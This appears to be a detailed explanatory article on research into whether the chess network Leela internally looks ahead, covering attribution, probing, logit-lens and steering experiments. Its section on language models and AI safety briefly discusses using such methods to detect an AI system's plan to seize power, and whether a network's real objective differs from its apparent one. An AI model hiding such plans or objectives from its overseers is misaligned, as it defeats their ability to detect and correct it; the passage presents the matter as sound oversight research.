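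This result again shows look-ahead, in a different and stronger network. Lin and colleagues started from the first move and found the rook features on h4 among those that affect that move, whereas Jenner and colleagues had to start from the principal variation. This is only one example, though, and the future move might not appear in other puzzles.

Two further cases involve the opponent. In one, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to defend that square. The pathway contains a feature on h7 for the knight's future protection, and another that carries this information back to the square where the knight will land. In the other, BT4 gives a 42.7% probability to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. Lin and colleagues read its pathway as including a later queen move to f7 and a plausible reply, Black's queen to e7. If that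 reading is right, the feature for Black's reply is the closest thing in either study to a representation of what the opponent will do. They don't report testing whether changing the reply changes the knight move's score.

### Separate pathways for rival moves

Lin and colleagues then compared the pathways for BT4's top two moves across many positions. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features shared by both sets by the number that appeared in at least one.

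| Positions | Overlap | Shared features out of 100, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (the top move leads by at least 80 points) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Undecided (it leads by at most 20 points) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features, for comparison | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

The top two moves therefore share far more features than chance would produce, but most of each pathway is separate. Some of the drop from 7.05% to 1.63% in confident positions could be noise in the second move's list. If the top move leads by 80 points, the second can't have more than 10%, and Lin and colleagues prefer to study moves above 25% because the effects are less noisy.

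They also measured how strongly the features affect one another. Cohesion is the average change in a later feature when an earlier one in the same pathway is switched off, and coupling is the same average when the two features are in different pathways. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%. The higher cohesion is unsurprising, because the researchers had picked the features in each pathway for their effect on the same move. But coupling could have been much higher than 1.8% if one move's pathway strongly affected the other's.

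Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. BT4's design encourages it, since a move's final score depends only on its starting and landing squares. As expected, the influential features are concentrated on those two squares in the later layers, and by the last layer almost all of the effect comes from them. Rival moves usually involve different squares, so their pathways have to separate eventually, whether or not the network looks ahead.

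### Scoring moves side by side

In a search three moves deep, the value of a first move a would be

V(a) = min over b of max over c of h(s_abc)

Here b is the opponent's reply, c is the player's next move, and h scores the position after all three moves. The search plays whichever first move has the highest V.

Leela's policy always does the last step in some form, because it ranks the scores of all legal moves. In Cruz's two-line puzzles, the scores of both leading moves also seem to depend on their own follow-ups. This is more than look-ahead along one line, and in a loose sense Leela does choose between lines. But neither study shows that Leela takes the minimum over replies or the maximum over follow-ups. It could score each first move from a single expected continuation, without considering alternatives along the way. The low coupling between pathways fits this kind of parallel scoring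 well, but it would also fit a real search that kept its branches separate until the end.

Cruz offers limited evidence on how Leela weighs different follow-ups, from 10 puzzles in which the first two moves are fixed and two different third moves give mate. In the example shown, both mates add support to the first move. If only the best line counted, a second mate would add nothing, so this looks more like adding up good signs than like search, though one example is weak evidence.

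Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a more flexible standard in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They observed their own network, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, drop an unworkable route and replace it with a longer one. Leela forms plans and acts on them in many tactical puzzles. Evidence that it evaluates plans by predicting their consequences is limited to results like the piece-movement ablations, and nobody has observed it abandon a line because of a reply it found.

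One result from Sandmann and colleagues also suggests that the policy doesn't choose moves by evaluating where each one leads. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which T82's middle layers favour the right move but its final output doesn't. In 97.0% of them, T82's own value network rates the position after the right move above the one after the move the policy chose. The value network has an advantage, because it gets a fresh pass with the first move already on the board. Still, a policy that reliably compared those outcomes internally would make this mistake less often.

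On present evidence, Leela looks ahead along more than one line and scores the first moves in parallel, which falls short of internal search as defined here. A direct test would use a tempting first move that fails to two different replies, and remove those refutations inside the network. If Leela takes a minimum over replies, the move's score should rise only when both refutations are removed. If it adds up the evidence against the move from each reply, removing either one alone should raise the score.

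## Could stored patterns explain the same results?

The commenter who explained the g6 sacrifice without look-ahead, p.b. on LessWrong, developed the objection further in September 2024 and tested it on Leela. A stored pattern for the sacrifice would also need information about h4, so patching or probing would detect that information whether or not the network looked ahead. In the comments under Jenner's post, p.b. argued that the difference between look-ahead and pattern recognition is "how it got there", and that patching and probing can't determine that even in principle.

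According to p.b., a network that learns an algorithm should generalize better than one that learns patterns. It should handle unfamiliar positions and need less training data, because a network that learns patterns has to be trained on many versions of each one. Long combinations should be especially hard for a pattern-learning network, because there are so many possible lines that almost every long one is new.

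In some toy tasks, a network first memorizes its examples and then switches to a general rule, which researchers call grokking. If Leela had learned to search, p.b. would expect a similar turning point in training, after which the network discards stored knowledge because it no longer needs it. In p.b.'s view, Leela hasn't reached such a point.

Jenner's best counterargument is that some mechanisms are shared across positions. The head L12H12 links the 3rd move to the 1st in many different positions, which separately stored patterns would not easily explain. Jenner considered the probe more debatable evidence of shared mechanisms. The sharing is limited, though, because L12H12 matters mostly in certain kinds of tactic.

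### Composed problems

To address this argument, p.b. used Leela's value output as well as its policy. If the network picks the first move of a mating combination because it has worked out the mate, it should also predict a near-certain win. But if it picks the move because similar moves were good in similar positions, it could predict only a middling chance of winning.

The test positions were chess compositions, which people invent as puzzles. They often look unlike positions from real games, and composers design their solutions to be hard to guess, so a network that only stores patterns should struggle with them. The positions came from a set of 193,704 problems that p.b. collected from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Removing those with made-up rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424, all with White to move and win.

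Many of these problems start with White so far ahead that several moves win, and the hard part is finding the fastest mate. Leela's training doesn't reward speed, so p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 are forced mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's moves, as is usual.

Leela's policy chose the right first move in a little over half of the 1,895 problems. That is impressive, since a random choice among 30 legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. But the details didn't look like calculation to p.b.:

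- Humans and search programs find deeper mates harder. Leela solved the deeper ones more often, if anything.
- When Leela chose the right move in a mating problem, its predicted chance of winning was around 40%, whether the mate was short or long. When it chose a wrong move, the prediction was around 30%.
- Among the problems it solved, the predicted chance fell towards zero as White's material deficit grew, even though White was winning in every one of them.

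The first result is the weakest. p.b.'s explanation is that the composer of a short mate has few later moves to make beautiful, so the first move tends to be more surprising. That's plausible, but it means mate length and the oddness of the first move vary together in this dataset. A network that looks ahead could show the same trend if it discarded odd-looking first moves early.

The winning chances are much harder to explain away. You can get a rough idea of their implications by assuming that Leela predicts 100% whenever it has worked out the mate and 30% otherwise. An average of 40% would then mean that it had worked out the mate in about one in seven of the problems it solved:

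100f + 30(1 − f) = 40, so f = 10/70 ≈ 14%

This is only an illustration because, as p.b. acknowledges, the solved and unsolved problems may differ in other ways. Leela could also find a mate in its policy without the value output making full use of it. In Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, though, patching the 3rd move's square affected both outputs, so when Leela does compute something about a future move, the value output normally depends on it. In most of the composed problems, Leela either did no such computation or didn't carry it as far as the win.

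A system can give a low forecast and still be searching. *Chess AI* (2021) is a useful comparison because it tested the complete Leela engine, including its external search, on a composed study.

After examining 60 million positions, the engine hadn't found the forced mate, and it put its winning chances below 6% with each of its top five moves. Its policy had assigned a probability of 7.4% to the right first move, a check on f6, and 15.8% to a capture on e3, which received 92.5% of the search. The mating line also includes a sacrifice by the side that is already behind in material, so nothing looks promising until the search reaches the mate. This was a single, exceptionally hard chess study, but it shows that a system that certainly searches can misjudge a won position in the same way as the policy network.

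### Lucky first moves

Jenner's main reply was that the problems may be too hard. Leela might not "know what's going on" in many of them, and may get the first move right partly by luck, because that move looks natural. In that case, the mediocre winning chances reflect the choice of problems and are weak evidence about positions where Leela does understand the tactic.

The weak-network filter behind Jenner and colleagues' 22,500 puzzles was meant to exclude lucky first moves of this kind. Jenner made several predictions about what would happen without such a filter:

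- The weak network would give the correct first move a sizeable probability in many of p.b.'s problems.
- Leela would be less confident in its choices than on the filtered puzzles.
- It would often go wrong later in the line, even after getting the first move right.
- Patching and ablation would have smaller effects.

Confirming the second prediction would be weak evidence, as Jenner said, because the filter kept only puzzles where Leela was already confident. The third prediction is the most useful. If Leela plays the first move but then misses the follow-up, it probably didn't rely on that follow-up when choosing the first move. Jenner offered to test the predictions if p.b. shared the dataset.

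Filtering the problems also occurred to p.b., who expected a different objection, that the test was rigged by choosing problems transformers are bad at and then showing that bigger transformers are bad at them too. The worry is fair, but it doesn't apply if you compare only problems that Leela solves. The most useful of these are the ones the weak network fails. If Leela's winning chances stayed near 40% on those problems, the lucky-move explanation would be much less plausible.

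By the end of the exchange, Jenner and p.b. were closer than their titles, with "evidence" for and against, might suggest. Jenner found it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. According to p.b., the results were also compatible with a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps. To prove that Leela has no look-ahead ability, p.b. thought, researchers would need control over the training data or much better interpretability methods.

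They still disagreed about how much the experiment rules out. According to p.b., it rules out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of Leela's skill at puzzles or at predicting results. Jenner objected to the phrase "ruling out" because this test, too, used a narrow set of positions. They also disagreed about the point where stored patterns end and search begins. Jenner pictures a range from a literal look-up table to a brute-force search with no heuristics, with Leela far from both ends. Any move away from the look-up table means storing less, so on this picture the change is gradual and has no particular turning point.

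Jenner has the stronger argument about what can be ruled out, but the experiment does weaken any claim that Leela's look-ahead is general. A general procedure should work on strange positions as well as familiar ones, at least when the mate is short.

### Accuracy on mates in one to five

The effect of depth on Leela looks very different on Lichess puzzles. Lin and colleagues measured BT4's accuracy without search on 20,000 puzzles for each mate length from one to four moves, and on 5,000 labelled as mates in five. Miłosz and colleagues later tested the same network, reusing the puzzles for mates in one to four. They accepted any move that kept the forced mate, but counted a puzzle as solved only if BT4's top choice did so at every turn.

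| Mate in | Last move of the line | Lin and colleagues | Miłosz and colleagues | First move only, rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3rd | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 5th | 89.0% | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 7th | 77.6% | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 9th | 70.7% | 58.0% | 75% |

The two teams' scores differ most on mates in five. Lichess also uses that label for longer mates, so Miłosz and colleagues kept only the 4,465 puzzles where the mate takes exactly five moves. That should have made their set easier, yet their score is lower, so the scoring rules probably differed as well.

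Longer puzzles also give BT4 more chances to make a mistake, which would lower its score even if every move were equally hard. The last column roughly corrects for this. After the first move of a mate in four, a mate in three remains, and BT4 solves 92.6% of those. If the remaining mates are about as hard as the average mate in three, BT4 must find the first move about 77.2/92.6, or 83%, of the time. The first move itself seems to get harder as the mate gets longer.

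This is the pattern p.b. expected from a system that calculates but didn't find in the composed problems. The two tests differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. BT4 is larger and stronger than T82, which p.b. presumably used, since p.b. worked from Jenner and colleagues' code. Lichess puzzles come from human games, so they resemble Leela's training positions much more than compositions do, and nobody designed their first moves to surprise a solver. p.b. also kept only positions with a single winning move, whereas the Lichess mates include positions where other moves also win, or where several moves keep the mate.

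Lower accuracy on longer mates is weak evidence for look-ahead over stored patterns. A network that follows a line internally has more steps to get right when the mate is further away, and only 15 layers to work with. A network that stores patterns also does worse on long mates, because each long pattern has more conditions and appears less often in training. To separate the two explanations, you would need to compare mates of different lengths whose motifs were equally common in the training data.

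The high scores on long mates are more puzzling. A mate in five ends on the 9th move, and Cruz found only weak signs that T82 represents even the 7th. Unless BT4 looks much further than T82, it must often find the first move of a mate in five without representing the mate. It might follow the line for a few moves and recognize the resulting attack as promising, or it might recognize the attack immediately. So even a network that looks ahead would need plenty of stored knowledge to get these scores.

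### How much could a network copy?

The crudest way to use stored patterns is to remember whole positions and play whatever worked in the most similar one. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They trained an image-editing model on three million Lichess puzzles to take a picture of the board and colour the squares where the best move starts and lands. They then compared its choices with those of a program that copies the move from the closest training position.

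The model found the first move in 56.0% of 10,000 new puzzles, and copying found it in 18.6%. When the closest training position differed on at least 13 of the 64 squares, the model's accuracy was still 50.4%, while copying fell to 8.7%. So simple copying can't account for the model's accuracy, and presumably Leela, which is far stronger, doesn't rely on it either.

Razlighi and colleagues also changed one piece at a time, much like adding the black knight on g2 in the g6 puzzle. In one position, the model plays a rook sacrifice that forces mate in three. Adding a white bishop on c3 covers h8, so the queen can give mate there at once, and the model switches to the queen move. Over many such changes that altered the best move, the model found the new best move 39.5% of the time, against 6.7% for copying. But it kept playing the old move 35.3% of the time.

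A stored pattern that lacks the right exception would produce those failures, but so would incomplete look-ahead. The successes don't establish look-ahead either, because a pattern in p.b.'s sense has conditions attached, and "a bishop covers h8" is an easy condition to learn.

### Retraining Leela on helpmates

In the discussion with Jenner, p.b. proposed fine-tuning Leela on helpmates as a more direct test. A helpmate is a chess problem in which the pieces move as usual but both sides cooperate to get Black checkmated. Black usually moves first, so a helpmate in two consists of a black move, a white move, another black move and White's mate.

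This would change the search in a simple way. An ordinary search alternates between taking a maximum for one side and a minimum for the other. For a helpmate in two, the value of Black's first move a is

V(a) = max over b of max over c of max over d of m(s_abcd)

where b, c and d are the next three moves, and m is 1 if the final position is checkmate against Black and 0 otherwise. Every minimum has become a maximum. A reusable search could keep its machinery for generating moves and following lines, and change only how it chooses between them.

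Cooperation doesn't make the task trivial. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) proves that deciding whether a helpmate exists is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class are at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, so there is probably no quick rule that works in general. (The result concerns boards of unlimited size. On a normal board, a computer can solve a helpmate in two by trying every line.)

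If Leela has learned an algorithm for looking ahead, p.b. would expect it to learn helpmates much better than a network whose patterns are useless for the new task. Leela's own patterns would often be worse than useless in helpmates, because Black has to walk into mating attacks and block the king's escape squares with other black pieces. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition than search. For example, Leela already has heads that follow each piece's moves, and its features for checks and mates would still be useful.

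Leela could therefore beat a network trained from scratch under either account, and p.b. admitted that the result would probably be hard to interpret. A better version might train Leela only on helpmates in two and then test it on helpmates in three. A procedure that follows lines of play might extend to an extra pair of moves, but a collection of two-move patterns is very unlikely to. Researchers could also check whether L12H12 still carries information from the mating square to the square of the first move. If the old components learned the new task from only a few examples, that would be good evidence that Leela reused a mechanism. Success after long retraining would be much weaker evidence, since the network could have built a new mechanism.

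Nobody appears to have published this experiment as of December 2026. In a related project, Leela's developers adapted the engine to games in which it starts with a piece missing. Lc0 (2024) reports that networks became substantially stronger after fine-tuning on games at knight odds against an engine that imitates strong human play. Those networks adapted to unusual starting positions and a weaker opponent, but their goal was still to win. Tests of a similar transformer on chess variants are closer to the missing experiment because they change the rules.

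### Language models and AI safety

The question interested p.b. because the answer might have implications for language models, which are also transformers. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that transformers fit curves to their training data and generalize little beyond it. Chess offered a way to check this because calculation in chess is easy to define as making moves in your head and assessing the position you reach. p.b. reasoned that if transformers don't learn to calculate even in chess, language models may need new algorithmic ideas to reach human abilities.

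That inference has a large gap, as p.b. recognized. A language model can use many forward passes on one problem, writing down an intermediate step and taking it as input for the next pass, whereas Leela's policy has to choose its move in a single pass. Even proof that Leela only stores patterns would not show what a transformer can do over many passes.

Jenner's interest came partly from concerns about AI systems that plan. In the interview with Filan, he said it would be useful to have general methods for finding whether a model plans internally and where in the network it does so. He called the effect of the chess work on catastrophic risk "probably not that amazing", partly because chess is so clean. Planning in a language model could look quite different.

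A commenter on Jenner's post was more hopeful, suggesting that if researchers could read the future actions that justify a model's present ones, they might detect a plan to seize power without having to find an explicit goal inside the model. Jenner agreed that finding an explicit goal might matter less than the post had implied, but doubted that the methods would carry over easily. In chess, researchers know the rules exactly and can use a stronger engine to find out why a move is good, so they could choose puzzles where they already knew which line to look for. With an AI system acting in the real world, they might not have even one example where they knew for certain why it did something.

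Even for Leela, Jenner didn't think the experiments would have revealed whether the network is really aiming to win or has some other objective that usually coincides with winning. He was fairly optimistic that much more work on this one network could reveal this.

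## Does Leela play the winning move once it has found it?

Most of the look-ahead experiments used puzzles that T82 solves, where the future moves represented inside the network are consistent with the move it plays. Jenner and colleagues left open how Leela combines look-ahead with simpler heuristics. The puzzles T82 gets wrong are useful for studying this, because the future moves it represents may be inconsistent with the move it plays.

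In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (August 2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek read off T82's preferred move after every layer. In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output didn't. In their autumn 2026 revision, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they argue that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles and that a preference for safe play then overrides it.

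### Reading a move from every layer

Each transformer layer adds to the numbers for each square instead of replacing them, so the numbers after layer 5 are in roughly the same format as those after the last layer. The logit lens, which the LessWrong author nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, feeds the numbers from a middle layer straight into the output step. This gives the answer the network would produce if its remaining layers added nothing.

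T82 needs a modified version because of where it normalises its numbers. For each square, a layer computes

h′ = LayerNorm(αh + Attention(h))

h_next = LayerNorm(αh′ + MLP(h′))

Here h is the square's list of 768 numbers, MLP is the small network that processes each square separately, and α is a constant of about 2.34. LayerNorm brings the list to a standard average and spread, then multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Newer transformers usually normalise only the input to each component, not the running total. T82 applies LayerNorm to the running total twice per layer, so numbers taken straight from layer 5 would lack 18 rescalings that normally come before the output step.

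Sandmann and colleagues therefore still run the layers after the chosen one, but set their attention and MLP contributions to zero. They also set LayerNorm's learned constants to zero but keep its learned scaling factors. The policy output then uses all 64 squares as usual. Keeping the constants as well would change the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Other versions of the lens train a small translator for each layer to reproduce the final output. Leaving the translators out makes sense here, because they would tend to erase the differences between layers that this study examines. But without them, applying the output step to a middle layer may give a misleading readout. T82 also never uses these intermediate readouts, so a move ranked first in one of them isn't a move T82 has chosen.

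### Most of the strength arrives late

To compare playing strength across layers, the team ran a tournament in which each layer's readout was a separate player. Each pair played every one of 200 openings twice, swapping colours for the second game.

| Policy read from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
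| Full network | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly at first, barely changes between layers 5 and 11, and then more than doubles. The last layer adds almost 600 points, so the full network should score about 97% against the readout from the second-to-last layer. The readouts also played other bots on Lichess, and their ratings there rose similarly in the late layers.

The middle layers could still be doing useful work during the plateau, because the lens's score for the knight move to g6 can't reflect information that is still on h4. L12H12 moves that information to g6 in layer 12, where the ratings start to climb again. The timing fits look-ahead well, though other late computations could contribute to the jump.

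T82's ranking of moves also keeps changing until late in the network. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early layers' rankings correlate negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12. In GPT-2, a family of language models, the same measure rises almost steadily from layer to layer.

In one puzzle, Black gives up a knight on g3, White's h-pawn takes it, and a black rook mates on h6. The knight move first leads at layer 6, with 26.7%. By layer 9 a queen check on g1 has overtaken it with 49.0%, although the check loses the queen. At layer 12 the immediate rook move to h6 leads with 51.7%. The knight move regains the lead only after that, reaching 87.5% at the output. Sandmann and colleagues think the network may favor the rook move because it puts pressure on the h-file. But the rook also gives mate on h6 two moves later, so the lens may be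 picking up the third move of the line and scoring it as a candidate for the first.

### Puzzles that T82 forgets

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not at the output. They filtered the same Lichess puzzles in nearly the same way as Jenner and colleagues, so they still kept a puzzle only if T82 found the player's later moves when given those positions.

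The search produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles. T82 solves another 23,601 that pass the same filters. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the line includes a sacrifice, meaning the player's material falls below its starting level at some point. Forgetting is less common without the filters. The team's steering results imply that T82 forgets about 450 puzzles in an ordinary set of 10,000 from Lichess. Every other Leela network they checked also forgets some puzzles, including networks with 10 layers and networks a third as wide.

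In the paper's main example, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen:

| Policy read from | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Full network | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

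T82 ends up preferring the quiet queen move to c8, after which Stockfish puts Black almost five pawns behind.

The winning move is already the most probable after layer 0, which is far too early for the network to have followed a line of play. At that point, four queen captures, including the winning move, share 98% of the probability. The early layers seem to give captures high probability in general, and in this puzzle a capture happens to be right. At layer 12, however, the network separates the winning capture from the similar one on h2.

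"Forgotten" covers at least two kinds of case. A missed puzzle counts as forgotten if any of the 14 layers before the last ranks the right move first, even for a poor reason, so there are many chances to qualify. The right move is still ranked first at layer 13, the second-to-last layer, in only 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles (44%). In the other 56%, T82 ranked it first at an earlier layer but had dropped it by layer 13.

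### Look-ahead in puzzles that T82 gets wrong

If the right move had ranked first only by chance, the usual signs of look-ahead should be missing. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by repeating the three original tests on the forgotten puzzles. They measured the effect on the correct move's log odds, even though T82 doesn't play that move.

Patching was possible for 5,597 of the puzzles. Patching the 3rd move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Look-ahead counted as present in a puzzle if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects of the same patch on random squares. By this standard, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles.

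The probe predicted the 3rd move correctly in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Part of the gap may be unrelated to T82's failure, since probes on a network with random weights are also less accurate on the forgotten set. The team had to give the probe the square where the correct 1st move lands, because T82's own choice would have given it the wrong square.

In over 10% of the puzzles, zeroing the attention weight in L12H12 that links the 3rd move to the 1st lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5. In 61.6% of the puzzles, zeroing that weight had a bigger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the f1 puzzle, it lowered the probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Two of the other heads that Cruz had identified, L12H17 and L13H3, showed a similar pattern, while two heads in layer 11 had no visible effect.

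These results are good evidence that information about the future move reaches the right first move and raises its score, even when another move ends up with the highest score. They don't yet show that this information originally gave the right move the top score.

For that, the team looked at 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move led at layer 13, and checked whether it still led after they cut a link:

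| Link set to zero | Correct move loses the lead at layer 13 |
|---|---|
| 3rd move to 1st move in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The strongest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| 3rd move to 1st move in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The controls matter because the correct move often leads only narrowly at layer 13, with a median probability of 39%, so even a small disturbance can make it lose the lead. The difference between 44.4% and 7.5% is still large. Look-ahead was necessary for the lead in a good share of these puzzles, and probably in more than the experiment can detect, since the information may also travel by other routes. But in over half of the puzzles the correct move kept its lead without either link, and nobody has shown that look-ahead produced the lead in those cases.

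The revised paper concludes that the model "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". That is hard to accept in full given T82's value output. At the start of a forgotten puzzle, the player's estimated chance of winning averages 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. After the correct move is played in a forgotten puzzle, the average rises to 75.6%. In the f1 puzzle, the estimate rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

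Sandmann and colleagues explain the low forecasts by comparing them with the moves that T82 would play. They took the value output's forecast after each legal move and averaged these using the policy's own probabilities:

V̂(s) = Σ π(m) V(s after m)

The average chance of winning was 23.0%, very close to the direct forecast of 21.6%, so the value output is consistent with a policy that usually misses the win. However, T82's value output was trained on games in which an external search chose the moves, and such a search would nearly always find these wins. If T82 had fully calculated the mate on f1, its forecast should have been much higher than 1.4%. Late layers could be distorting both outputs, but a simpler reading is that T82 often computes strong evidence for the right move without establishing that the move wins.

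### A preference for safe moves

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. To test whether it becomes more cautious from layer to layer, the team borrowed the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation, which McGrath and colleagues had used to probe AlphaZero. For each concept c, such as the safety of the player's own king, they computed the change that layer ℓ's policy would bring about on average:

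Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) [c(s′) − c(s)]

The sum is over legal moves m, π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to m, and s′ is the position after m. Suppose the only legal moves are a check that lowers king safety by 20 centipawns and a quiet king move that raises it by 30. A layer that gives the check a probability of 80% has a preference of 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 30 = −10, while one that gives it 20% has a preference of +20.

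Unlike a probe, this doesn't ask whether the network represents king safety. It measures whether the moves a layer favours tend to improve it.

In 10,000 positions from games between strong engines, Leela's early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

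This shift is real, but calling it a safety bias is an interpretation. The late layers also play far better, and a player who improves from 1100 to 2268 Elo will stop making many unsound attacks. The measure also covers only one move ahead. After the knight sacrifice on g6, it counts the knight that Black can capture but not the mate that follows, so it treats sound and unsound sacrifices in much the same way. To show that caution causes the forgetting, the team had to change how cautious the network was and see what happened.

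### Steering T82 towards risk

Their method, activation steering, adds the same list of numbers to every square at one layer. To find the list, they calculated how a small change in the activations at that layer would alter the full network's preference for a concept, and averaged the result over all 64 squares in 10,000 game positions. This gives a direction v, which they scaled to length 1. The intervention is then

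h′ = h + α · n · v

where n is the average length of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength. (This α has nothing to do with the constant in LayerNorm.) A negative α makes the network care less about the concept.

The biggest improvement came from reducing the weight T82 gives to the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α = −0.5. This is a large change, since the added vector is half as long as the average activation. On the ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. T82 solved 519 new puzzles but no longer solved 129 others.

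To avoid picking a lucky setting, the team chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this 200 times. The average on the test halves was 92.4%. When they also used this procedure to choose among all the concepts and layers, it selected a safety-related concept every time. Steering in random directions helped much less.

They then applied the same setting to the large forgotten set, which they had not used to choose that setting. After they removed 53 puzzles that also appeared in the ordinary set, steering recovered 71.7% of the remaining 8,595.

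The steering experiment is the strongest evidence for their account, because it changes the supposed cause and recovers most of the forgotten solutions. But steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. A late override, in which T82 ranks the right move first and then drops it, can't explain those failures. Steering may simply make bold moves more likely, which helps in any set of puzzles where bold moves are usually right.

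Sandmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by measuring how well each concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidates. Concepts that do so more clearly tend to work better for steering, with correlations of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles and 0.37 for the best overall solve rate. But all four safety concepts helped more than this relationship predicts, though the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly. So a bias toward certain types of move explains some of the recovery, but apparently not all of it.

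An experiment at layer 2 also supports the override account. Steering T82 toward exposing the enemy king raised the share of puzzles it solved to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles this recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three-quarters of the gain appeared in the last layer. If steering had made T82 better at finding tactics, you would expect the gain to appear earlier.

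A useful test would be to steer T82 while cutting the links in L12H12 and L13H3. If steering lets the network play a move that look-ahead already supported, it should recover far fewer puzzles with the links cut. If steering mostly promotes bold moves, cutting the links should make little difference.

The steering results also cover only puzzles, and the 129 losses there could understate how much steering would hurt play in real games. Most positions in a game contain no winning sacrifice, and a player that gives less weight to threats will sometimes overlook a threat. Training on puzzle solutions made BT4 a weaker player, and steering could have the same effect.

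### What the training search would have chosen

T82 might get these puzzles wrong because the search it learned to imitate also gets them wrong or spreads its visits over several moves. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate T82's training data.

On forgotten puzzles, the search gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, and it visited that move most in 99.4% of cases. If these positions had come up in training, T82 would have learned to play the solution. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, the policy read from layer 13 was also closer to the search's visit counts than the final policy was, compared with only 7.3% of solved puzzles.

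The training objective is therefore not the cause. T82 has presumably learned a tendency that suits the positions it trained on, and applies it in rare positions where it doesn't fit. Lin and colleagues explained BT4's hesitation over the queen mate on h7 in a similar way, so the problem may not be limited to T82.

The external search corrects most of these errors. The team ran Leela's full engine twice, once with its normal policy and once with the policy read from layer 13. The value output was the same both times.

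| Search budget (positions) | Forgotten, normal policy | Forgotten, layer 13 | Solved, normal policy | Solved, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

With a budget of one position, the engine plays the policy's top move, so the 0% and 100% in that row follow from how the team defined the two sets. With more search, the engine tries the neglected move and evaluates it. The late layer delays this by giving the move a low starting probability, but rarely prevents it.

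In the first row, the last layer also does more good than harm, even on puzzles. It corrects about 5,500 answers in the solved set that layer 13 gets wrong, and spoils about 3,800 in the forgotten set that layer 13 gets right. Removing it to cure the excess caution would make T82 worse at puzzles and, judging by the tournament, far worse at chess.

### When other tendencies outvote look-ahead

An ordinary tree search that finds a forced mate will choose it, because no other move can have a higher value. In T82, look-ahead is only one influence on the choice of move. Information about the 3rd move raises the score of the 1st, but a quiet move can still score higher for other reasons.

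A wrong answer from T82 doesn't show that it failed to look ahead, so puzzle scores can underestimate how often it does. To predict its move, researchers who have found a look-ahead mechanism would also need to know how strongly the network's other tendencies counteract it. Sandmann and colleagues call one of these tendencies a safety prior, and they don't yet know how T82 implements it.

The later layers' tendency to override sound sacrifices also complicates Wentworth's proposal to retarget a learned search. Even if someone redirected T82's look-ahead towards keeping pawns, those layers would still favour moves that tend to win ordinary games of chess, and might override the new plans too.

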